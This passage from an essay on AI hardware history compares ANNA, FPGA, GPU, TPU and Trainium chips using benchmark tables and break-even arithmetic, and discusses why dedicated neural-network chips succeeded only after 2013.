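| FPGA board | 0.75 milliseconds |
| ANNA board | 1.02 milliseconds |
| Sun SPARC workstation with two processors | 12.3 milliseconds |

Here ANNA is only 12 times as fast as the workstation, which gives a catch-up time of about six years. Much of the difference between 12 and 500 probably comes from differences in workstation speed. The first layer alone has 78,400 connections, so the SPARC evaluated at least 6.4 million connections per second. LeCun's factor of 500 implies a workstation speed of only about 260,000 per second. Workstations improving at 52% a year would have needed almost eight years to gain that much speed, which suggests that the earlier comparison used an old machine or a slow program.

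According to Säckinger and colleagues, the ANNA board was also slower than the chip on it, because the board's signal processor could supply only about five million instructions and five million bytes per second.

Even with the correct starting lead, the catch-up formula does not explain how the FPGAs came out ahead, because it assumes a rival that improves at a steady rate, as ordinary processors did. An FPGA already shared most of ANNA's advantages, because its user could arrange it as many small arithmetic units working on short numbers. On Cloutier's board, four FPGAs together formed a systolic array of 12 by 12 cells that did the arithmetic, and a fifth controlled them.

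The FPGA board also avoided multiplication. Each neuron's output could only be a power of two, such as 1/2 or 1/4, with a plus or minus sign. In binary, multiplying a weight by 1/4 moves its digits two places to the right, so 0.11 becomes 0.0011. Shifting digits this way needed about 40% less circuitry than an 8-bit multiplier, and the network recognized characters just as well.

The comparison is limited because the times in the table cover only the 86% of connections that the board handled. The last two layers needed more precision and ran on the host computer. But the FPGAs were ordinary commercial parts, and Cloutier used the slowest version on sale. FPGAs improved at the same rate as microprocessors because they relied on the same manufacturing technology, and a customer could get a faster board by buying newer FPGAs.

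Cloutier also timed the FPGA board against Net32K, another Bell Labs chip, at finding small patterns in a 512-by-512-pixel black-and-white image. The times are in milliseconds.

| Pattern size, pixels | FPGA board | Net32K board | PC with a 90 MHz Pentium | Net32K's lead over the PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 | 1.5 | 6.25 | 114 | 18 times |
| 8 × 8 | 6 | 6.25 | 238 | 38 times |
| 16 × 16 | 24 | 6.25 | 961 | 154 times |

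The Net32K board always worked on patterns of 16 by 16 pixels, so it took as long to find a small pattern as a large one. It was four times as fast as the FPGAs on the largest patterns but a quarter as fast on the smallest. If PCs got 52% faster each year, they would have caught up with Net32K in 12 years on the largest patterns and seven on the smallest. The FPGAs could also handle images with many shades of grey, which Net32K could not.

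AT&T used signal processors instead of either custom chip to read checks and mail, even though the ANNA board was 43 times as fast as its signal processor on the digit network. The board had to have a signal processor anyway, so leaving out ANNA removed a chip and the special programming it needed. The signal processor also calculated with 32-bit numbers, so it could run the network without the retraining that ANNA's low-precision numbers required.

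On its own, the signal processor could read about 23 digits per second (3 million connections per second divided by 130,000 per digit). Where that was enough, extra speed had no value. The processor was too slow for some work, such as running a network of two million connections that separated and read the digits of a zip code in one step. This took about two-thirds of a second, while the ANNA board at its best would have taken five milliseconds. But signal processors were getting faster every year, and AT&T did not have to fund each new one from check-reader sales alone.

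### GPUs: specialized chips with a mass market

Early GPUs were specialized chips too, and most general software still cannot run on a GPU. But gamers bought them in huge numbers, so neural-network researchers did not have to pay for the design. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally estimated that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. Even at the $97,500 a year that Thompson and Spanuth assume for a programmer's pay, taxes and benefits, that is almost $300 million.

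Graphics and neural networks both apply the same simple arithmetic to many numbers at once. Nvidia's P100 graphics chip of 2016 ran at about a third of the clock speed of an Intel server processor of the time, but it could do 3,584 calculations at once, while the Intel processor could do 28. The P100 also had almost ten times the memory bandwidth. In Nvidia's own tests, servers with two P100s were five times as fast as servers with two Intel processors on some physics programs and more than 35 times as fast on the neural network AlexNet.

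Intel's researchers objected in 2010 that comparisons of GPUs with CPUs often used poorly optimized CPU programs. When they optimized the programs, the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast. Thompson and Spanuth reply that programmers rarely optimize CPU software so thoroughly. Custom chips had lost despite larger leads, but the GPU's lead kept growing. Between 2006 and 2021, the FP32 speed of GPUs grew by 35% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, while CPU speeds on the SPECint benchmark grew by 22% a year. Gamers paid for a new generation of GPUs every few years, so the GPUs that CPUs had to catch up with kept getting faster.

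A mass-market processor also needed usable software. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed Cell, a specialized processor that went into the PlayStation 3 games console in 2006. It was discontinued three years later, partly because it was hard to program. Almost every computer already contained a GPU by then, but only the most determined programmers used one for anything except graphics. Nvidia made such uses much easier with CUDA, a programming system for general calculations on its GPUs. Late in 2010, Dally started a project at Nvidia that became cuDNN, a library of neural-network routines.

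Some researchers used GPUs before these tools were available. Hooker cites papers on using GPUs for neural networks and similar calculations from 2004, 2005 and 2006, before CUDA came out, and LeCun mentions work at Microsoft, Stanford and the Swiss institute IDSIA. These researchers could test the idea by running an experiment on a card made for games. Thompson and Spanuth consider this important because companies find it very hard to predict what they would gain from a chip that does not yet exist. Even technically sophisticated companies told them they often could not tell whether a redesign would work at all. A company proposing a neural-network chip in 2005 would also have had to forecast a market that hardly anyone expected.

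AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky trained on two gaming GPUs at the University of Toronto, convinced the field. It won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had five guesses to name the object in each photograph. AlexNet failed on 16.4% of the photographs, compared with 25.8% for the best program of 2011.

AlexNet's developers reported at the time that training took five to six days. Dally said about two weeks in his 2026 lecture, but the developers' figure is better because they ran the training. A CPU 2.5 times slower, as in Intel's comparison, would have needed about two weeks, while one 35 times slower, as in Nvidia's, would have needed more than six months. Neither ratio was measured on the GPUs that Krizhevsky used, but the difference shows how much the case for GPUs depends on the quality of the CPU program.

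According to Hooker, Google used 16,000 CPU cores that same year to train a network that learned to recognize cats, and a year later another team did the same job with a few GPUs. AlexNet's developers released their code, and LeCun recalls that within two years almost everyone in computer vision was using convolutional networks.

### Whether computing power, data or software held neural networks back

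Dally argues that computing power was the last thing neural networks lacked, and that GPUs supplied it. AlexNet was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, and both techniques existed in the 1980s. Large collections of labelled images existed by 2008 or 2009.

Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations. A typical workstation of the 1990s, at 10 million operations per second, would have needed about 1,600 years. Even the best dedicated chips would have been too slow. T0 would have needed more than 30 years at the speed it reached on its large speech network, ignoring its memory limits.

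But Dally himself dates the arrival of suitable data to 2008 or 2009. If so, slow computers alone delayed AlexNet by three or four years at most. Until that data arrived, a faster computer would have had no ImageNet to train on.

LeCun includes scarce data among the causes of the delay, but handwriting and speech recognition both had enough data. For handwriting, researchers in the 1990s also had enough computing power, and networks went into use reading checks. For speech, it was only around 2009 that groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM cut error rates significantly by replacing older statistical models with deep networks. Slow computers or weaker training methods can explain the delay in speech, but scarce data cannot.

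Dally considers the algorithms largely complete by the 1980s, while LeCun lists improved methods among the causes of the revival around 2013. One improvement replaced the smooth functions in older neurons with a simpler one that sets negative values to zero. Another, dropout, switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not just memorize its examples. LeCun says these changes made it possible to train networks with a dozen layers by backpropagation alone. AlexNet's basic method was old, as Dally says, but it is unclear how well the 1980s version would have worked on the same GPUs.

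LeCun cites the lack of shared software as another cause. It slowed researchers down but did not stop his group from building a successful check reader. Shared software probably helped neural networks spread more after the first successes than before them. Convolutional networks were already setting records at tasks such as detecting pedestrians before 2012, but most computer-vision researchers ignored them. AlexNet combined a much more visible result with code that others could run.

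Hooker gives a broader explanation, the hardware lottery, in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost for decades because a CPU fetches data and instructions through a narrow connection to memory, which suits long chains of varied instructions better than large matrix multiplications. Hooker also describes a software lottery. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which handled logical rules well but were awkward for neural networks. This made rule-based AI easier to work on, which Hooker argues helped keep it popular.

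The hardware lottery explains how a good idea can look like a failure for years, and it fits the history of image recognition well. It is hard to test, as Hooker acknowledges, because nobody can rerun the 1990s with different chips. The check readers are evidence against a strong version of it, since they succeeded on signal processors not designed for neural networks. GPUs suited neural networks because graphics also depends on large amounts of parallel arithmetic, but it was lucky that millions of people wanted that arithmetic for games.

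Hooker's account of dedicated chips agrees with Thompson and Spanuth's model. Hooker writes that ANNA and similar chips were promising but short-lived because each new version required expensive custom silicon, and without a consumer market there were too few users to pay for it. Even if the data for ImageNet had existed in 1995, somebody would have had to finance several generations of neural-network chips before one was fast enough to learn from it.

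## What made dedicated chips succeed after 2013

A company that runs enough neural networks can finance a dedicated chip without selling it to others. Google did this with the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it began using in its data centres in 2015. Intel's ETANN and Berkeley's T0 did not lead to a lasting line of chips, but the TPU is now in its eighth generation.

### The voice-search forecast

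*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) traces the TPU back to 2006, when Google began discussing whether to put GPUs, FPGAs or custom chips in its data centres. For years Google decided against all three because only a few programs could have used special hardware, and those ran almost for free on spare server capacity.

The case for dedicated chips became stronger in 2013, when Google calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognizing the speech, its data centres would have to double in size. Doing that with ordinary CPUs would have been very expensive.

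Google bought GPUs for training and started designing a chip only for inference, which was meant to deliver ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. The engineers first tried FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips that had overtaken ANNA in the 1990s, but dropped them because GPUs were faster at the time.

Google designed, tested, built and installed the TPU in 15 months, compared with the two to three years that Hooker estimates for a new chip. The company saved time by leaving out features. The TPU plugs into an existing server, as a GPU does, and the server's CPU sends it instructions, so it needs no circuits to fetch its own. Google also left out many power-saving features and the ability to skip multiplications by zero. In a test with one of Google's networks, the chip used 88% of its full power at a tenth of its full load.

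### 65,536 multipliers

The core of the chip is a systolic array of 256 by 256 cells. On every clock cycle, each cell can multiply two 8-bit whole numbers and add the product to a sum. At 700 million cycles per second, the peak speed is

256 × 256 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second.

The chip loads one weight into each cell before a calculation starts. It uses each input in 256 multiplications after a single read from its on-chip memory, which saves energy because these reads use much more power than the arithmetic.

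The TPU has 28 megabytes of memory on the chip. Four store the sums as 32-bit numbers, and the other 24 hold each layer's inputs and outputs, so these never have to leave the chip between layers. The weights are too large for this memory, so they come from eight gigabytes of external memory.

The TPU has only about a dozen instructions, and one of them multiplies a batch of inputs by all the weights in the array. For a batch of 200 examples, that instruction performs 13 million multiply-accumulates, compared with 64 for the matrix instruction of Nvidia's V100. Control circuits therefore occupy 2% of the chip, while the array takes up about a quarter and the 24-megabyte memory almost a third.

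### Tests on six production networks

All but one of the engineers behind the 2017 evaluation had worked on the TPU. They compared it with two chips Google was using in the same data centres, an 18-core Intel Haswell server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU. The K80 figures below are for one of the card's two dies.

| | Haswell CPU | K80 GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, trillion operations per second | 1.3 (floating-point) | 2.8 (floating-point) | 92 (8-bit) |
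| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| On-chip memory, megabytes | 51 | 8 | 28 |
| Power when busy, watts | 145 | 98 | 40 |

The test programs were six networks that Google ran for its own services, and they represented 95% of its neural-network inference. Two were fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Two were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence such as a sentence one step at a time, and two were convolutional networks. The table gives speeds in trillions of operations per second.

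| Network | Multiply-accumulates per byte of weights | TPU's speed limit | TPU's measured speed | Lead over the CPU | Lead over the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, first | 200 | 14 | 12.3 | 41 times | 17 times |
| Fully connected, second | 168 | 11 | 9.7 | 19 times | 60 times |
| LSTM, first | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 times | 8 times |
| LSTM, second | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 times | none |
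| Convolutional, first | 2,888 | 92 | 86 | 40 times | 25 times |
| Convolutional, second | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 | 71 times | 26 times |

On an average weighted by how much Google used each kind of network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU.

Memory bandwidth limited four of the six networks. The array can do 46 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, but the external memory delivers only 34 billion bytes of weights, so to keep the array busy the chip has to use each byte

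46 trillion / 34 billion ≈ 1,350 times.

A fully connected network uses each weight once per example, so with a batch of 200 examples it uses each byte of weights 200 times and can reach at most 15% of the chip's peak speed. Convolutional networks apply the same weights across an image, which is why one of the two tested came close to the peak. The other was much slower than its limit, partly because some of its layers were too small to fill the array and partly because its final layers were fully connected and were delayed by loading weights.

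Jouppi and colleagues also modelled changes to the design. With the K80's type of memory, the TPU would have been about three times as fast and used another ten watts. They would have liked to include it, but they had only 15 months. A faster clock would have made almost no difference on average, and a larger array would have slowed the chip down. For example, one of the LSTMs uses 600 by 600 weight matrices. The TPU's array covers such a matrix in nine blocks, which take 18 microseconds in total. A 512 by 512 array would need only four blocks, but each would take four times as long to load, for a total of 32 microseconds.

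### The seven-millisecond limit

People use a service less when it responds slowly, so Google's developers set strict time limits. For the first fully connected network, 99% of requests had to finish within seven milliseconds. A chip works most efficiently on large batches, but larger batches take longer.

| Chip | Batch size at about 7 ms | Inferences per second | Batch size without the limit | Inferences per second |
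|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 16 | 5,482 | 64 | 13,194 |
| GPU | 16 | 13,461 | 64 | 36,465 |
| TPU | 200 | 225,000 | 250 | 280,000 |

The TPU was 17 times as fast as the GPU on this network with the time limit, but would have been less than eight times as fast without it.

CPUs and GPUs have features such as caches and multithreading that improve their average speed but make the time for any single request harder to predict. The TPU runs one program at a time and executes its instructions in a fixed order, so its running time hardly varies. Developers can therefore choose a batch size that brings the response time close to the allowed limit.

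The engineers had not planned for this advantage. In 2014, some people at Google expected developers to accept large batches, which would have let the TPU reach its peak speed. But one team that had asked for a response-time limit of ten milliseconds that year lowered the limit to seven when it moved its network to the TPU.

### How large the lead really was

Google doesn't disclose what it pays for chips, so Jouppi and colleagues used performance per watt as a stand-in for performance per dollar. In each range below, the first number is the unweighted average across the six networks, and the second is the average weighted by use.

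| TPU server's lead in performance per watt | Over the CPU server | Over the GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all the power | 17–34 times | 14–16 times |
| Leaving out the host CPUs | 41–83 times | 25–29 times |

Google justified the project with the second row, which shows the effect of adding TPUs to existing servers. The first row is more useful to someone buying complete machines.

Both rows also favour the TPU because the CPU ran the networks in floating-point numbers. Google's programmers had rewritten only one network to use 8-bit numbers on the CPU, and it then ran about 3.5 times as fast. If the others had gained as much, the range of 41 to 83 would have fallen to between 12 and 24. Much of the lead over the K80 also came from shorter numbers. The TPU's peak was 33 times the K80's in operations per second, but only about eight times the K80's in bit-operations, counting the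 K80's numbers as 32 bits.

Nvidia soon added fast 8-bit arithmetic. By the time the evaluation came out, Nvidia's P40 chip could perform 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which cut the TPU's lead in peak speed from 33 times to two. But the P40 was rated at 250 watts and the TPU at 75, so the TPU was still more than six times as efficient at peak speed, even though it was made with an older 28-nanometre process and the P40 with a 16-nanometre one.

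### What had changed since the 1990s

Adaptive Solutions had to find customers for CNAPS, while Google knew how much work its chip would do before designing it. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that by 2013, a chip with a tenfold lead had to sell about 27,000 units to break even. Google did not publish how many TPUs it installed, but the design cost in that estimate was $30 million, which is small compared with the cost of doubling Google's data centres.

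Google also knew that neural networks worked, because they had cut word errors in speech recognition by 30%, the biggest improvement in 20 years. But its engineers avoided building the chip around any one kind of network. At a leading computer-architecture conference in 2016, all nine papers on neural-network chips dealt with convolutional networks, which made up only 5% of Google's work. The TPU could also run the other kinds because its array multiplies any matrix.

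Low precision was an old idea, and ANNA had already used 6-bit weights to read digits. An 8-bit multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one. But unlike researchers in 1990, who had most needed help with training, Google could train its networks on GPUs and use the new chip only for inference.

The software already existed too. Google's developers wrote their networks in TensorFlow, the company's programming framework, usually in 100 to 1,500 lines. The TPU's software translated these programs automatically the first time they ran, so developers did not have to rewrite them. T0's designers, by contrast, had written much of their own software. Amdahl's Law still limited the gains. For the second fully connected network, exchanging data with the host computer took 76% as long as the TPU's own work.

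Slow progress in CPUs made dedicated hardware worth considering. CPUs improving by 10% a year would take about 35 years to close a 29-fold lead, compared with about nine years at the early-2000s rate of 48%. But this does not explain why Google chose a TPU over a GPU, because GPUs were improving quickly, as the P40 showed. The TPU stayed competitive because Google had enough work to justify paying for one new generation after another. Having a large buyer was probably the most important of these changes, because T0 had a working network, suitable precision and good software but still had no successor.

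### Training with bfloat16 and linked chips

The first TPU could not train networks because most corrections to an 8-bit weight would round to zero. In 2017, Google announced a second TPU that could train them. It used bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format from the company's research group Google Brain.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Range, roughly | One-bit products per multiplication |
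|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 10^−38 to 10^38 | 576 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 10^−7 to 10^5 | 121 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 10^−38 to 10^38 | 64 |

Training often produces very small numbers. A derivative of 0.000000001 becomes zero in FP16, so developers who use that format multiply the loss by a large constant and correct for it later. Bfloat16 has the same exponent range as FP32, so it can represent the derivative without this scaling. It is less precise, with rounding errors of up to 0.4%, but neural networks tolerate that well. Multiplying the significant digits of two bfloat16 numbers takes no more one-bit products than multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers. The chip adds the products in FP32, and developers usually also keep the weights in FP32 so that small corrections accumulate.

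Training a large network also takes many chips. In the simplest arrangement, which Dally describes in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, each chip trains a copy of the network on different examples. After every batch, the chips exchange their corrections to keep the copies identical. A network with a billion weights produces two gigabytes of 16-bit corrections per batch. Sending them over a connection that carries one gigabyte per second takes two seconds, during which a chip as fast as the first TPU could have done 184 trillion operations.

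Google therefore built fast links into the TPU, so each chip could exchange data directly with its neighbours. These links connected up to 256 chips in the second generation and 1,024 in the third.

### The TPU and Trainium in late 2026

Google split the eighth generation of its TPUs into separate chips for training and inference. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, argues that the two jobs now place different demands on a chip. According to his article *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the training chip, TPU 8t, has more arithmetic capacity, and the inference chip, TPU 8i, has more memory bandwidth. Each can still do the other's work, but less efficiently.

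Google can link 9,600 TPU 8t chips into one system with a peak of 121 billion billion operations per second, or about 12,600 trillion per chip. The system is nearly three times as fast as the previous generation's. The TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, about 14 times as much as the first TPU. Google sized this memory to hold the intermediate results that a reasoning model stores while it writes. By Google's figures, the TPU 8i delivers 80% more performance per dollar than its predecessor.

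Google added two more versions in November 2026. Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, reports that the TPU 8i Max has twice the arithmetic speed and memory of the TPU 8i and is meant for models that work with very long documents. The TPU 8tx is meant for customers such as governments and regulated companies, and keeps data and weights in a protected part of the hardware while a model is using them.

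According to Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, the TPU now has nearly 100 customers outside Google, some of whom install the chips in their own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million H100s. That shipment is about 30 times Thompson and Spanuth's break-even volume of 27,000.

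AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) lists Trainium3, one of Amazon's chips for training and inference, at 2,520 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with 144 gigabytes of memory and 4.9 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. To run at full speed, it must perform about 510 operations for each byte it reads from memory, compared with 2,700 for the first TPU.

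Amazon's Trainium3 chip is only about half as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as the Blackwell Ultra chip in Nvidia's GB300, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator, competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*. Amazon makes up for this by linking more chips. Its largest system has 144, twice as many as Nvidia's GB300 rack, and is slightly faster in 8-bit arithmetic. According to Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025), this system has 4.4 times the computing power of the Trainium2 version. Each chip is about twice as fast as its predecessor, so more than half of that gain came from using more chips.

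Amazon plans to release the Trainium4 in the second half of 2027. In the past year, Amazon has raised its target for the chip's arithmetic speed from six to ten times the Trainium3's, and its target for memory bandwidth from four to five times, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's annual cloud conference. If Amazon meets both targets, arithmetic speed will again have grown twice as fast as bandwidth.

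Amazon also used AI agents in the design. The agents ran hundreds of experiments in parallel and made an important training circuit 30% more energy-efficient in under a week. Such work used to take months. If agents save as much time on the rest of a chip, they will lower the fixed design cost and make dedicated chips worthwhile for smaller buyers.

Amazon is still buying GPUs. Matt Garman, the head of its cloud business, said the company will install two million more from Nvidia over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

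### Whether custom chips are cheaper than Nvidia's

Google's and Amazon's chips look much cheaper than Nvidia's per peak bit-operation per second, according to Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 |

But Epoch priced Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturers, while the prices of Nvidia's chips include its high profit margin. The TPU v6e leads the GB300 by a factor of 2.5. That lead would have vanished if Google had sold the chip for 2.5 times what it paid, a gross margin of 60%. The Trainium2 would have lost its lead at a margin of 47%.

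Amazon's rental prices suggest that customers get only a small part of the saving. In *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available* (2024), Amazon promises 30% to 40% better price-performance than renting its H200 GPUs. Epoch's figures for the same quarter show the Trainium2 with 4.7 times the performance per dollar of the H100 and H200. Amazon's margin can explain part of the difference. The rest may come from the cost of the servers, which Epoch leaves out, and from programs running further below peak speed on the Trainium2.

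The figures are therefore little evidence of whether dedicated chips are better designed than GPUs. But they do show why a very large buyer would want its own chip. Even if the design is no better, the buyer avoids paying Nvidia's margin.

### How far to specialize

Dally thinks GPUs have already captured most of what specialization offers, since their instruction overhead is down to about 11%. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, he accepted that every designer has to decide how much arithmetic and how much memory bandwidth to put on a chip, and that no choice suits every program. The separate TPUs for training and inference are a decision of this kind. He objects to restrictions that save nothing, such as building one version of attention into the circuits. (Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token to the earlier ones.)

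Dally's main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. It used a new form of attention that compresses the model's intermediate results, and mixture of experts, a method that runs only part of the network for each token. A chip with an older form of attention built into its circuits could not have benefited from the new form. He also mentioned GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network that outperformed its predecessor VGG with roughly a tenth of the operations because of its different layout.

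He added that a chip with a narrower purpose does not take much less time to design. An engineer can describe the core calculation in an afternoon, but most of the work goes into the memory system, the on-chip network and the programmable parts around it.

Etched, an American startup, takes the opposite view. In June 2024 it announced Sohu, a chip that can run only transformers, and argued that only about 3% of an H100's transistors do matrix multiplication. This does not contradict Dally's figure, because he was counting energy and Etched was counting transistors. Idle circuits use little energy but take up space that could hold more multipliers.

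Etched said that a server with eight Sohu chips would generate more than 500,000 tokens per second with Llama 70B. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so each chip would have to perform

500,000 × 140 billion / 8 ≈ 8,750 trillion operations per second.

Nvidia's B200 has an 8-bit peak of about 5,000 trillion operations per second without sparsity. If the B200 reached 40% of that in practice and Sohu met Etched's target, Sohu would be about four times as fast. Nvidia releases a new generation every two years, so that lead wouldn't last long.

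The Canadian startup Taalas went further and built the weights of a single model into the circuits. In February 2026 it put its first chip, the HC1, online as a public chatbot. Taalas reported about 17,000 tokens per second for one user with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights. A conventional chip would have to read

8 billion × 17,000 = 136 trillion weights per second

from memory to match this, about 40 times as many as an H100 can read in 8-bit form. The HC1 avoids the memory wall because its weights never move.

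The Taalas chip can never run a different set of weights. Its model is also small. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 200 times as many weights and would need about 200 such chips. To fit the model on the chip, Taalas shortened most of the weights to about three bits, which made the answers somewhat worse.

The greatest risk is that the model becomes obsolete. If the cost of reaching a given benchmark score keeps falling about 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, even a tenfold cost advantage would last only

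ln 10 / ln 13 ≈ 0.9 years.

Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months, because only two layers of the chip have to change. If so, its chips could pay off for a company that expects to run a model unchanged for most of a year.

Amazon chose a middle course by designing a chip and a model together. 界面新闻's *亚马逊推出Trainium3SR芯片，加速AI推理，Trainium4算力目标提升至10倍* (2026) describes the Trainium3SR, which pairs a Trainium3 with a second chip built around SRAM, the fast memory normally found inside processors. 智东西 reports that Ergo, the open-weight model Amazon designed alongside this system, generates 2,200 tokens per second. Dally said that Blackwell GPUs generate about 250 tokens per second for each user and that Nvidia was aiming for 2,500 to 5,000. The figures are for different models, so they can't be used to rank the hardware, but both companies are clearly trying to generate tokens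 faster.

In the long run, Dally wants to combine both approaches in a GPU with some configurable blocks. A compiler would decide which parts of a program to run on the ordinary processors and which to turn into custom circuits. He said Nvidia is still far from achieving this.

Dally's argument assumes that algorithms will keep changing in ways that prevent a specialized chip from running them well. An audience member suggested that new algorithms are limited to what GPUs run well, and Dally called that "a very good thing". But if researchers mostly develop methods that suit GPUs, the changes should be easier to predict, and a chip that is fast at the same matrix operations could run many of the new methods well. TPUs have done so for a decade. Google began using the first one two years before its researchers published the transformer, and later generations run transformers on the same kind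 of systolic array.
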